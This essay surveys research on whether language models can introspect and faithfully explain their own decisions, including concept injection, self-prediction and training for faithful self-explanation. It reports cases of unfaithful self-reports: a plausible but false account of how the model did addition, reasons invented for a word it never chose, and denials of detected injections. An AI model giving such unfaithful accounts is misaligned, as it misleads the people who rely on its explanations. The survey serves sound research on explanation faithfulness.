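Testing an explanation against a model's later answers shows whether the explanation is useful, but not where it came from. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanation cannot come from the process it is supposed to describe. If a doctor asks a model why its summary left out a patient's allergy, the model produces its reply the same way it produced the summary, by predicting one token after another. Sarkar reasons that a genuine explanation would have to draw on the activations, parameters or training data behind the summary, and that the reply cannot reflect these if the model has no access to them when writing it.

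Sarkar calls such texts *exoplanations* because they come from outside the process they are about. He reaches the same conclusion when a single prompt asks for both the output and the explanation, because the request may lead to a better-argued output but the explanation is still ordinary predicted text. One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. The example shows the danger of trusting a confident reply, although the lawyers were asking about a fact, not the model's reasons. Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still help people think critically about an output, provided the system warns them that it can't explain its own behaviour.

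Sarkar's argument holds only if the model has no access to the earlier process. In a transformer this is only partly true, because the stored keys and values are a partial record of how the model processed page four. He is right about whatever that record leaves out, and his argument is much stronger if the doctor asks in a new conversation. But in the original conversation a faithful explanation is possible, and only experiments can show whether models use the record to produce one.

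### A poem and a temperature setting

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose counting a self-report as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. The model doesn't have to observe the state directly or be conscious of it.

Comșa and Shanahan's first example fails this standard. Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps. In the last step, it said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it cannot do. They allow that some of the other steps could loosely correspond to something in the model. The rhyme in the first two lines, for instance, did influence the later ones. But they think it far more likely that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work.

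The second example concerns the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Before the final softmax turns the scores of all possible next tokens into probabilities, the model divides each score by the temperature T:

p(token) = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(score ÷ T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The model picks the higher-scoring token 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 66% of the time at 1.5. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

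The model can't look up its temperature setting or know it from training, because whoever runs the model sets it each time. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. It did better when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then estimate its temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", called the imagery unconventional, and answered "HIGH".

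These answers meet the standard, since the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer. Comșa and Shanahan were illustrating a concept and didn't measure how often the model was right. But even a model that was always right would have no special knowledge of itself, because anyone who read the sentence could make the same guess. A model could likewise explain the missing allergy by rereading its summary and noticing that everything in it concerns the present admission. That might well be the right reason, but the doctor could work it out from the summary too.

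### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model has privileged access to facts about itself by training two models on the same facts about one of them. The earlier comparison with borrowed explanations lacked this control.

Researchers asked each model to predict its own behaviour, such as the second character of its response to a given prompt. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then gave it the prompt to check its prediction. Before further training, models did little better than guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and another model on as many examples of the first model's behaviour.

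Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour on new tasks better than the other model did. Llama was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, was right about Llama only 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour made no meaningful difference. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any questions about itself. After this training, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

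Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by *self-simulation*, in which a model starts to compute its response to the prompt, then reads off the second character without writing the response down. This would help the model predict its response better than outsiders can, but it would give the model no insight into its reasons. Similarly, a person can predict whether they will laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it, without knowing what makes it funny.

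Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed when the response was long. They couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write, the sentiment of their own film review or the length of a response. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Both failures are discouraging for the doctor, who is asking about a long output and about what influenced it.

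Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict itself better for that reason alone. A fair comparison would need a second model nearly identical to the one it predicts.

Their own study used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model's probabilities show directly which sentence it favours:

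ΔDirect = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

If the first sentence is four times as probable as the second, ΔDirect is log 4, or about 1.39. Song and colleagues also asked the model which sentence was better English, and calculated ΔMeta, the difference between the log probabilities of its two possible answers. If models have privileged access to their knowledge of grammar, a model's ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of a near-identical model.

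One study compared 21 open models, including copies of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict. The match was weak, with correlations no higher than 0.25. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where models can't agree merely because they all know the right answer.

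The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. Perhaps models don't normally have this kind of self-knowledge but can acquire it through training. One could test whether this knowledge is privileged by repeating Binder and colleagues' experiment with a near-identical copy of the model as the outsider.

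### Adding 36 and 59

These tests compare what a model says with what it does, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic compared a Claude model's explanation with the computation behind its answer. They found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated roughly how large the sum was, and the other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If, for example, the first path narrows the sum down to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

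When asked how it had reached the answer, the model wrote that it had added the last digits, carried the one and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. This explanation is plausible but not faithful. The model could have learned it from the many texts that teach addition, but those texts don't describe the two paths that it developed during training.

The prediction tests would not have detected this. An observer who believed the model carries the one would always predict the correct sum, which is usually the model's answer. The explanation would therefore score very well even though it does not describe what the model did.

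However, this error is less serious than leaving out a planted hint, because the model correctly identified the digits as the inputs and was wrong only about the procedure. A doctor asking about the omitted allergy mostly wants to know what the omission depended on, such as the length limit or the focus on the present admission. A model could get that right without being able to describe its computation, so the addition case alone doesn't show that its answer to the doctor would be false.

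### Injecting a concept

Self-reports are usually difficult to check against a model's activations, because researchers don't know everything the activations represent. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with *concept injection*, which means adding a concept's activation pattern to the model's activations and then asking the model what it notices. The researcher knows which concept was added and can check whether the model reports it.

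Lindsey first calculated a vector v for each of 50 random words, much as one calculates an emotion vector. He prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average activations for other words.

He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. From just before this question until the end of the response, he added the vector to the activations h at one layer:

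h′ = h + αv

The strength of the injection is α. The text of the prompt is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't find the concept by reading. A second model judged the responses. A response succeeded only if it was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought, identified the concept, and reported the thought *before* using the injected word. Otherwise, the model could have noticed that it was writing about, say, aquariums for no reason and inferred the injection from that. The last condition rules out the kind of inference that Gemini made about its temperature.

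Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with injections at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its success rate at an arbitrary layer would be lower. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The model often failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones led to garbled text. In one trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model responded, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected the response even though the model denied detecting it, much as planted hints change answers without appearing in the explanation.

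Lindsey considered several simpler explanations. The injection might have made the model more inclined to say yes to anything, but it didn't increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions. The model might also have said yes because that gave it a reason to talk about the concept, so Lindsey told it to name any concept if it detected nothing, which let it mention the word either way. The model still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials. Injecting random vectors, even at a much higher strength, led it to report an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

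These results depend heavily on the model expecting an injection. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the concept. He also warns against trusting the details of successful reports. The model might correctly report a thought about shouting and add that the thought seems "overly intense", but the experiment can verify only that the model detected an injection and named the right concept.

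### Using the record of an earlier response

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to Sarkar's argument, because it concerns something the model has already written. Lindsey has the model read a sentence and say what word comes to mind. He then replaces its response with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asks whether it meant to say that. The model usually apologises and says the word was an accident.

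The model could reach this verdict just by rereading the conversation, since "bread" doesn't fit. To find out whether it also uses its earlier activations, Lindsey injected the concept "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the replaced word. The text of the conversation was unchanged, but Claude Opus 4.1 apologised less often and more often said that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting an unrelated word, as a control for the mere presence of an injection, didn't have a similar effect, and neither did injecting "bread" *after* the replaced word.

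The model's answer to a question about its earlier response therefore depended partly on what it had computed before that response. This contradicts the strict version of Sarkar's claim, since some information about the earlier process was available and affected the self-report. But it doesn't make the model's explanations reliable. When the model accepted the word as its own, it also invented a reason for thinking of bread. The people in the choice blindness experiment did the same when they gave reasons for choosing a face they had actually rejected.

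The effect was strongest in a layer slightly over halfway through the model, which was not the layer where the test of injected thoughts worked best. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for different kinds of self-report instead of one general ability. A model's success at detecting an injected concept is therefore weak evidence that it can give its reasons for a summary.

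### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked whether models are equally good at detecting an injected thought and identifying what it is. They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of trials but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. The ranges for Llama were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model reported a thought in the few dozen trials without an injection. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things rather than concepts related to the injected one, such as "river" for "ocean". Related guesses would be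 expected if the models could partly identify the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They think the right answers arise because the injection also makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. Two further experiments support this. When the researchers wrote the injected word into the model's side of the conversation beforehand, the model named the concept much more often, but its detection rate rose less. When they stopped the injection before the response began, Qwen named the concept far less often. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which there is a real signal that something happened and an invented story about what it was.

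Their controls also cast doubt on some of the detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these at the same layer, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of its reports. But counting its yes answers clearly exaggerates what it can detect.

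Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept into the earlier part of its context. But its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the last few layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that introspection is possible for AI, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial that it noticed something is therefore poor evidence that it didn't detect it.

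The same study reaches a different conclusion from Lederman and Mahowald about content. With the document, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, compared with 0.61 bits without it. Identifying the concept every time would give about 3.17 bits, so the model had only partial information. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection could have made the model more likely to name the concept without recognising it.

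### The attention heads behind the reports

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the model that produce such reports. They replaced the open question with a task that can be scored without a judge. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". Only the first token of its answer counts, so it can't draw on anything it has already written.

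| Model | Right position, with injection | Right answer "none", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

All three models beat the 10% expected from guessing among the ten positions, so they could often locate the change. The result somewhat overstates their ability, since Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama also named a position in more than a third of the runs without an injection. The models scored below chance when the injected vectors were random but the same size, so they were not simply responding to the size of the disturbance.

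The researchers then copied the outputs of selected attention heads from runs without an injection into runs with one, and vice versa. They found that in each model, 32 *gate heads*, about 3% to 4% of all heads, influence whether the model reports a change at all. One or two *router heads* in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to another token, the model tended to name that token instead.

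Restoring the gate heads to their normal state made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the position. So a model can have information about a change but fail to report it because another part of the computation blocks the report. According to Zou and colleagues, earlier work by Macar and colleagues also found two stages, with early signals of an injection suppressing later signals that produce "no" by default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise describes detecting an injection as separable from identifying its content.

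### Checking a self-report from the inside

Zou and colleagues explain how models report an artificial disturbance, but the doctor needs to know whether a model is giving its real reason for a decision. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) come closer to this by asking whether the computation behind a self-report resembles the computation behind the decision it describes.

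Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character has preferences over five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine, but the training data included only the characters' choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked the model how much weight each character gives each attribute, and compared its answers with the weights implied by its own choices.

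The model learned to act on the intended preferences well before it could report them. After 1,000 steps of training, the weights implied by its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but the weights it stated correlated with those implied by its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the training never included questions about the weights.

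Atkinson and colleagues suspected that the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that put things into words could use them. To test this, they trained small additions to each version of the model on new characters, which gave them 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made similar choices, but only one described them faithfully. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the addition contributed to the choices and to the self-reports, then compared the two patterns using cosine similarity. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, layer 38 mattered most for both the choices and the self-reports. In the unfaithful ones, layer 38 still mattered most for the self-reports, but layer 49 mattered most for the choices.

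This is the most promising method so far for checking an explanation without knowing the right answer, because it compares how the model produces the decision with how it produces the report, and ignores what the report says. It has been shown to work only with models chosen for being either very faithful or very unfaithful. All the faithful models were built on the later version and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier version, so other effects of longer training could account for part of the difference. The self-reports were also about stable preferences the model had learned, whereas the doctor is asking about one decision in one summary.

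### What a model can put into words

A model can only report its reasons if they are in a form that it can turn into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues developed a method for finding such content in a model's activations. They measured how a tiny change in an activation at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J for each layer, which they use to translate an activation h into words:

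lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Multiplying by J estimates what the activation would contribute to the final layer, norm rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. Ranking these scores gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out content that the model could mention in many situations, not only in the text at hand. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the *J-space*.

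The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words, so it isn't surprising that the model can report its contents. Stronger evidence comes from changing those contents. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, Claude silently picks a sport and the lens shows "Soccer". When the researchers replace that pattern with the one for "Rugby", Claude names rugby as the sport it was thinking of, so its report depends on this content, as a faithful report should.

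The J-space contains only a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10% of the model's total activity. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

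So a model can use different information to write than it uses to describe what it is doing. After the replacement, Claude would have named the wrong language if asked which one it was reading, even though its writing showed that it had processed the language correctly. This may partly explain the mistaken account of addition, although nobody appears to have tested that. It also suggests that whether an explanation is accurate depends on whether the cause passed through the J-space.

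Summarising relies partly on content that Claude can report. When the researchers removed the contents of the J-space, Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before, but its summaries became worse than those of a much smaller model. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication without realising the risk, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in Claude's J-space while it was still reading the message. This fits the earlier result with Tylenol and suggests that Claude could put into words at least some of what it registers about danger.

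The method is approximate. It finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and many medical terms take several, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. A cause may also have no word for it. For example, the J-space can contain "allergy" but may not contain the fact that the model gave the allergy slightly less weight than the blood results.

### From an injected concept to an omission

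Explaining why it left something out is harder for a model than any task in these experiments. An injected concept is added to the model's activations, and Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that models detect it mainly because it is out of place. A model that leaves out an allergy may have nothing unusual in its activations. It may have processed every line normally and given the allergy too little weight.

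If the model registered the danger while summarizing, its stored keys and values may still contain that signal. Lindsey's experiment with replaced words shows that a later answer can depend on such stored information, so the model might truthfully say that it noticed the allergy. But the doctor's question mentions the allergy, which could put "allergy" and "dangerous" into the J-space even if the model hadn't registered the danger earlier. To answer accurately, the model would have to distinguish finding the allergy alarming now from having found it alarming during the summary.

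If the model never registered the danger, it would have to report that a signal was missing to answer truthfully. The closest evidence is a test in which Lindsey subtracted concept vectors from the model's activations instead of adding them. At a suitable strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed a change about as often as with ordinary injections, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern. The test is an imperfect match because the concepts were not already part of the conversation, and subtracting a vector doesn't necessarily represent the absence of its concept. Still, it gives no reason to think that a model can tell what is missing from its own activations.

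Even a model that could report both kinds of state might be unable to explain why it left the allergy out. It writes a half-page summary one token at a time, and at each step mentioning the allergy is only one of many possible continuations. There may be no single step that rules the allergy out, and so no single state that a faithful explanation could report.

Lindsey's method could at least show whether a model's explanations of its omissions depend on what it registered. Researchers could give a model the same patient record many times and change only the model's activations at the allergy, strengthening a danger signal in some runs and weakening it in others. They would then insert the same summary, which omits the allergy, as the model's own response and ask why the allergy is missing. As controls, they could change the activations at another line, or only after the summary. If the model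 said more often that it had overlooked the allergy when the signal was weak, its explanations would depend partly on its own earlier processing. If the explanations were the same in every condition, they would come from the text alone, and the doctor could learn as much by showing the record and summary to a different model.

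## Training models to report what they weigh

Most of the models in these experiments had not been specifically trained to describe their own decisions. These included GPT-4o, whose importance ratings were a poor guide to its own summaries. Some researchers have therefore trained models on accurate self-reports. But a model could learn to write convincing explanations, or memorise a few facts about itself, and still be unable to say what led to a particular decision.

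### Preferences with known weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between two products for each of 100 invented characters. Macbeth bought apartments, for instance, and Thor bought refrigerators. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, and a negative weight meant that the character wanted less of that attribute. Atkinson and colleagues later adopted this design.

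A character picks product A if this total is positive and product B if it is negative:

total = Σ weight × (A − B) ÷ range

In one case from the study, Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum cleaners. The products in this table come from the study, but the ranges and weights are invented.

| Attribute | A | B | Range | (A − B) ÷ range | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 500 | −0.66 | 40 | −26.3 |
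| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 20 | 0.15 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 40 | 0.35 | 80 | 28.0 |
| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | 20 | 0.10 | −30 | −3.0 |

The total is 14.2, so Bourne buys A, although it is weaker and louder. Common sense would not reveal his weights. A sensible guess, such as 70 for suction, −40 for noise, 30 for capacity, 60 for the hose and 50 for filtration, correlates with them at −0.10.

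The models learned from 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights. They then made 50 new choices for each character, and Plunkett and colleagues used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted those choices:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Σ β × (A − B) ÷ range))

Each β is the weight the model actually gave an attribute. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had mostly learned the preferences.

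The researchers asked the models to state how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations where the models could not reread their choices. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models' reports of preferences that they had not trained into them, such as which breakfast cereal the models thought Jean Valjean would choose. The table shows how well the stated weights correlated with the weights behind the choices.

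| Preferences | Who stated the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in | Original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained in | Model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained in | Model trained on choices and reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Not trained in | Model trained on choices | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Not trained in | Model trained on choices and reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

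This is the closest test so far of whether a model can state its own priorities. Before GPT-4o was trained to report its weights, its stated weights accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights it used. After training, they accounted for about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result they know of for people is a correlation of about 0.80.

### Self-knowledge or common sense

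A convincing style can't explain the result for the preferences that the researchers trained in, because the weights were random and the original models could not guess them. The improvement after training on reports didn't come from memorisation either, because the test used characters whose weights had never appeared in the training data.

But the models may not have observed anything about how they choose. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that a model learning to choose for Bourne could also have learned to describe him correctly, as it might learn any other fact about a character. Atkinson and colleagues found that the computations behind choices and reports overlapped more in models that reported faithfully. This is evidence against choosing and reporting being entirely separate skills, but it came from a different model.

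The evidence is weaker for preferences the researchers did not train into the model. Common sense probably shapes both the choices and the reports in those cases. Any capable model might predict that Valjean, a poor man for much of *Les Misérables*, would want cheap cereal. Plunkett and colleagues did not check whether one model's reports would predict another model's choices equally well.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to answer the question. The prompt asks how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that strongly prefers quiet products might answer 80 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the scoring requires −80. Examples of correct reports would teach it to use the minus sign, which would raise the correlation without improving its self-knowledge.

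### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did compare self-explanation with explanation by another model. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model, and established the right answers by experiment:

- What kind of text activates a particular direction in the model's activations? The answer might be "city names".
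- How does the output change if an activation from one sentence replaces the corresponding one in another? For example, the researchers might take an activation from "Rome is the capital of" and insert it while the model completes "Paris is the capital of".
- Would the answer to an exam question change without a hint, and if so, to what?

For the second and third kinds, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B both learned to answer questions about Qwen3-8B. An answer counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what the output would be.

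| Question about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training improved Qwen's predictions of its own behavior. Before training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the answer changed in about half. Llama was trained on the same data about Qwen, so Qwen's advantage over Llama in predicting Qwen's behavior fits the definition of privileged access.

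The results for the first kind of question suggest that a model's close relatives share its advantage in describing its activations. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, its own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and Llama 3.1 70B, which is much larger but less similar to the target, scored 74.1 at best. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to similar activations, which is essentially the objection Song and colleagues had raised to Binder's experiment.

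Memorising descriptions can't account for the scores. A method that copied the description of the most similar direction in the training data scored only 58.5. Llama reached 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training data, compared with 35% for Qwen. This quick learning suggests that Llama could already use its own activations and mainly had to learn how to describe them.

In these experiments, training changed the model that did the explaining but not the target model, so Qwen was, strictly speaking, learning to explain an earlier version of itself.

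### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Suppose a model answers A when a question contains the hint "A", and B when it doesn't. It is trained to explain that removing the hint would change its answer to B. During training, the model stops following the hint and answers B either way, so the explanation is no longer true. If the model has only memorised its training explanations, it will keep predicting that removing the hint would change its answer.

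Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that models often described their new behaviour instead. They call this *introspective coupling*: a model's explanations match its current behaviour better than the earlier behaviour on which its training explanations were based. Their training minimised

explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

where the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original and current answer probabilities, and λ determines how strongly the training discourages such changes.

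With λ set to 1, Qwen3-8B's explanations of how hints affected it matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours called for different explanations, the model gave the one for its current behaviour 79% of the time. That figure was 82% for moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63% for how the user's stated identity affected whether the model refused a request. With λ set to 0, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

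Guo and colleagues wrote in their ICML 2026 abstract that coupling occurs only when the training explanations remain similar enough to the model's behaviour. In one test, they kept rewriting the explanations so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched, and the model's explanations became useless at 60% or below.

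The explanations can come from a different model. Those for Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases, but Qwen trained entirely on Llama's explanations still described itself better than it described either original model, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The 70% threshold is therefore not a general rule. It came from runs with a learning rate five times as high, so each training step changed the model more. At the usual rate, wrong explanations did much less damage.

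Two other results in the full paper don't fit the proposed condition. Higher learning rates moved the model further from its original behaviour, yet made coupling stronger. When Guo and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, behaviour changed less, but coupling appeared only if the added set was large enough. They regard the conditions for coupling as an open problem.

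The researchers controlled unusually well for the possibility that the model's behaviour had just become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's answers and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the changed model's own 88%. Because both started out as the same model, the comparison largely meets Song and colleagues' objection.

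Guo and colleagues also copied activations between runs and measured the effects on the model's answers and on its explanations. Across positions, the two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model with coupling, 0.53 in the model trained with λ at 0, and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the explanations came to rely on some of the same computation as the answers.

The model could also explain behaviour it acquired during the same training. The researchers taught Qwen answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", without training it to explain them. Qwen then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions 90.5% of the time. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers did no better than chance at explaining this behaviour.

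These results make it unlikely that the models only memorised facts about themselves, but the models may still lack information about why a hint influences them. To predict its answer without a hint, a model can start answering the question while ignoring the hint, as in Binder's idea of self-simulation. Its explanations would then change with its behaviour automatically. It isn't clear that the models do this, because copied activations that changed the hint-free answer also changed the explanation in only one of the two directions tested. Each model was also trained and tested on a single task, with explanations in a fixed format.

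### Naming influences in ordinary sentences

A doctor would need explanations in ordinary prose. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to mention an inserted word in their explanations if, and only if, it had changed their answer. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is inserted before "stays late", the model might instead answer that Jordan wants to take the credit.

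The researchers scored the models by the correlation between influence and mention:

φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of influential words the explanation mentions, b the number of influential words it omits, c the number of uninfluential words it mentions, and d the number of uninfluential words it omits. If a model mentions 40 of 50 influential words and 10 of 50 uninfluential ones, φ is 0.6. Mentioning every inserted word, whether or not it had influence, does not raise φ.

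Cheah and colleagues first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a random word had changed their answer. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the same models had to explain their answers, they often claimed that the word had made no difference, even though they had learned to detect such influence.

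Reinforcement learning worked better for disclosure. The researchers rewarded an explanation for mentioning something that had influenced the answer, or for leaving out something that hadn't, and φ for random words reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The scores for planted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the right answer, are identical to three decimal places for both kinds of training. This looks like a reporting error, so the results for random words are safer to use.

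The improvement carried over to datasets the models had not trained on, but barely to other kinds of influence. Llama trained on random words scored 0.18 on planted opinions, while training on opinions did not help with random words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to explain their decisions in general.

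The controls are also weaker than in the work on coupling. The researchers ruled out simple tricks such as copying large parts of the prompt into the explanation. But they used the original model's answers to determine which words were influential, and did not measure how much those answers changed during training. So the explanations might fit the original model better than the trained one.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether training transfers between styles of explanation. They used two versions of Tulu 2, an older open model, and found the most influential word in each text by removing one word at a time:

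influence = P(answer, full text) − P(answer, text without the word)

When a model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative, the word that decides its answer might be "hate". The researchers trained models to name this word, blank it out, or replace it with one that would reverse the answer, such as "love". They counted an explanation as faithful if removing or replacing the word changed the model's answer.

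Faithfulness improved in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. For example, when the larger model named the most important word in social media posts, faithfulness rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. The rate is still low partly because one word often can't change the answer. Even the words the researchers chose for training changed this model's answer only 30.4% of the time. Training on the correct labels alone brought little or no improvement, so practice at the task doesn't explain the gain.

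Training in one style also helped with the others. For example, a model trained to name the important word became better at blanking it out or replacing it. The gains carried over much less to new tasks. Training a model to name words in social media posts improved faithfulness by 7.2 percentage points when the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points when it classified news. Training in the other two styles did not reliably help on new tasks.

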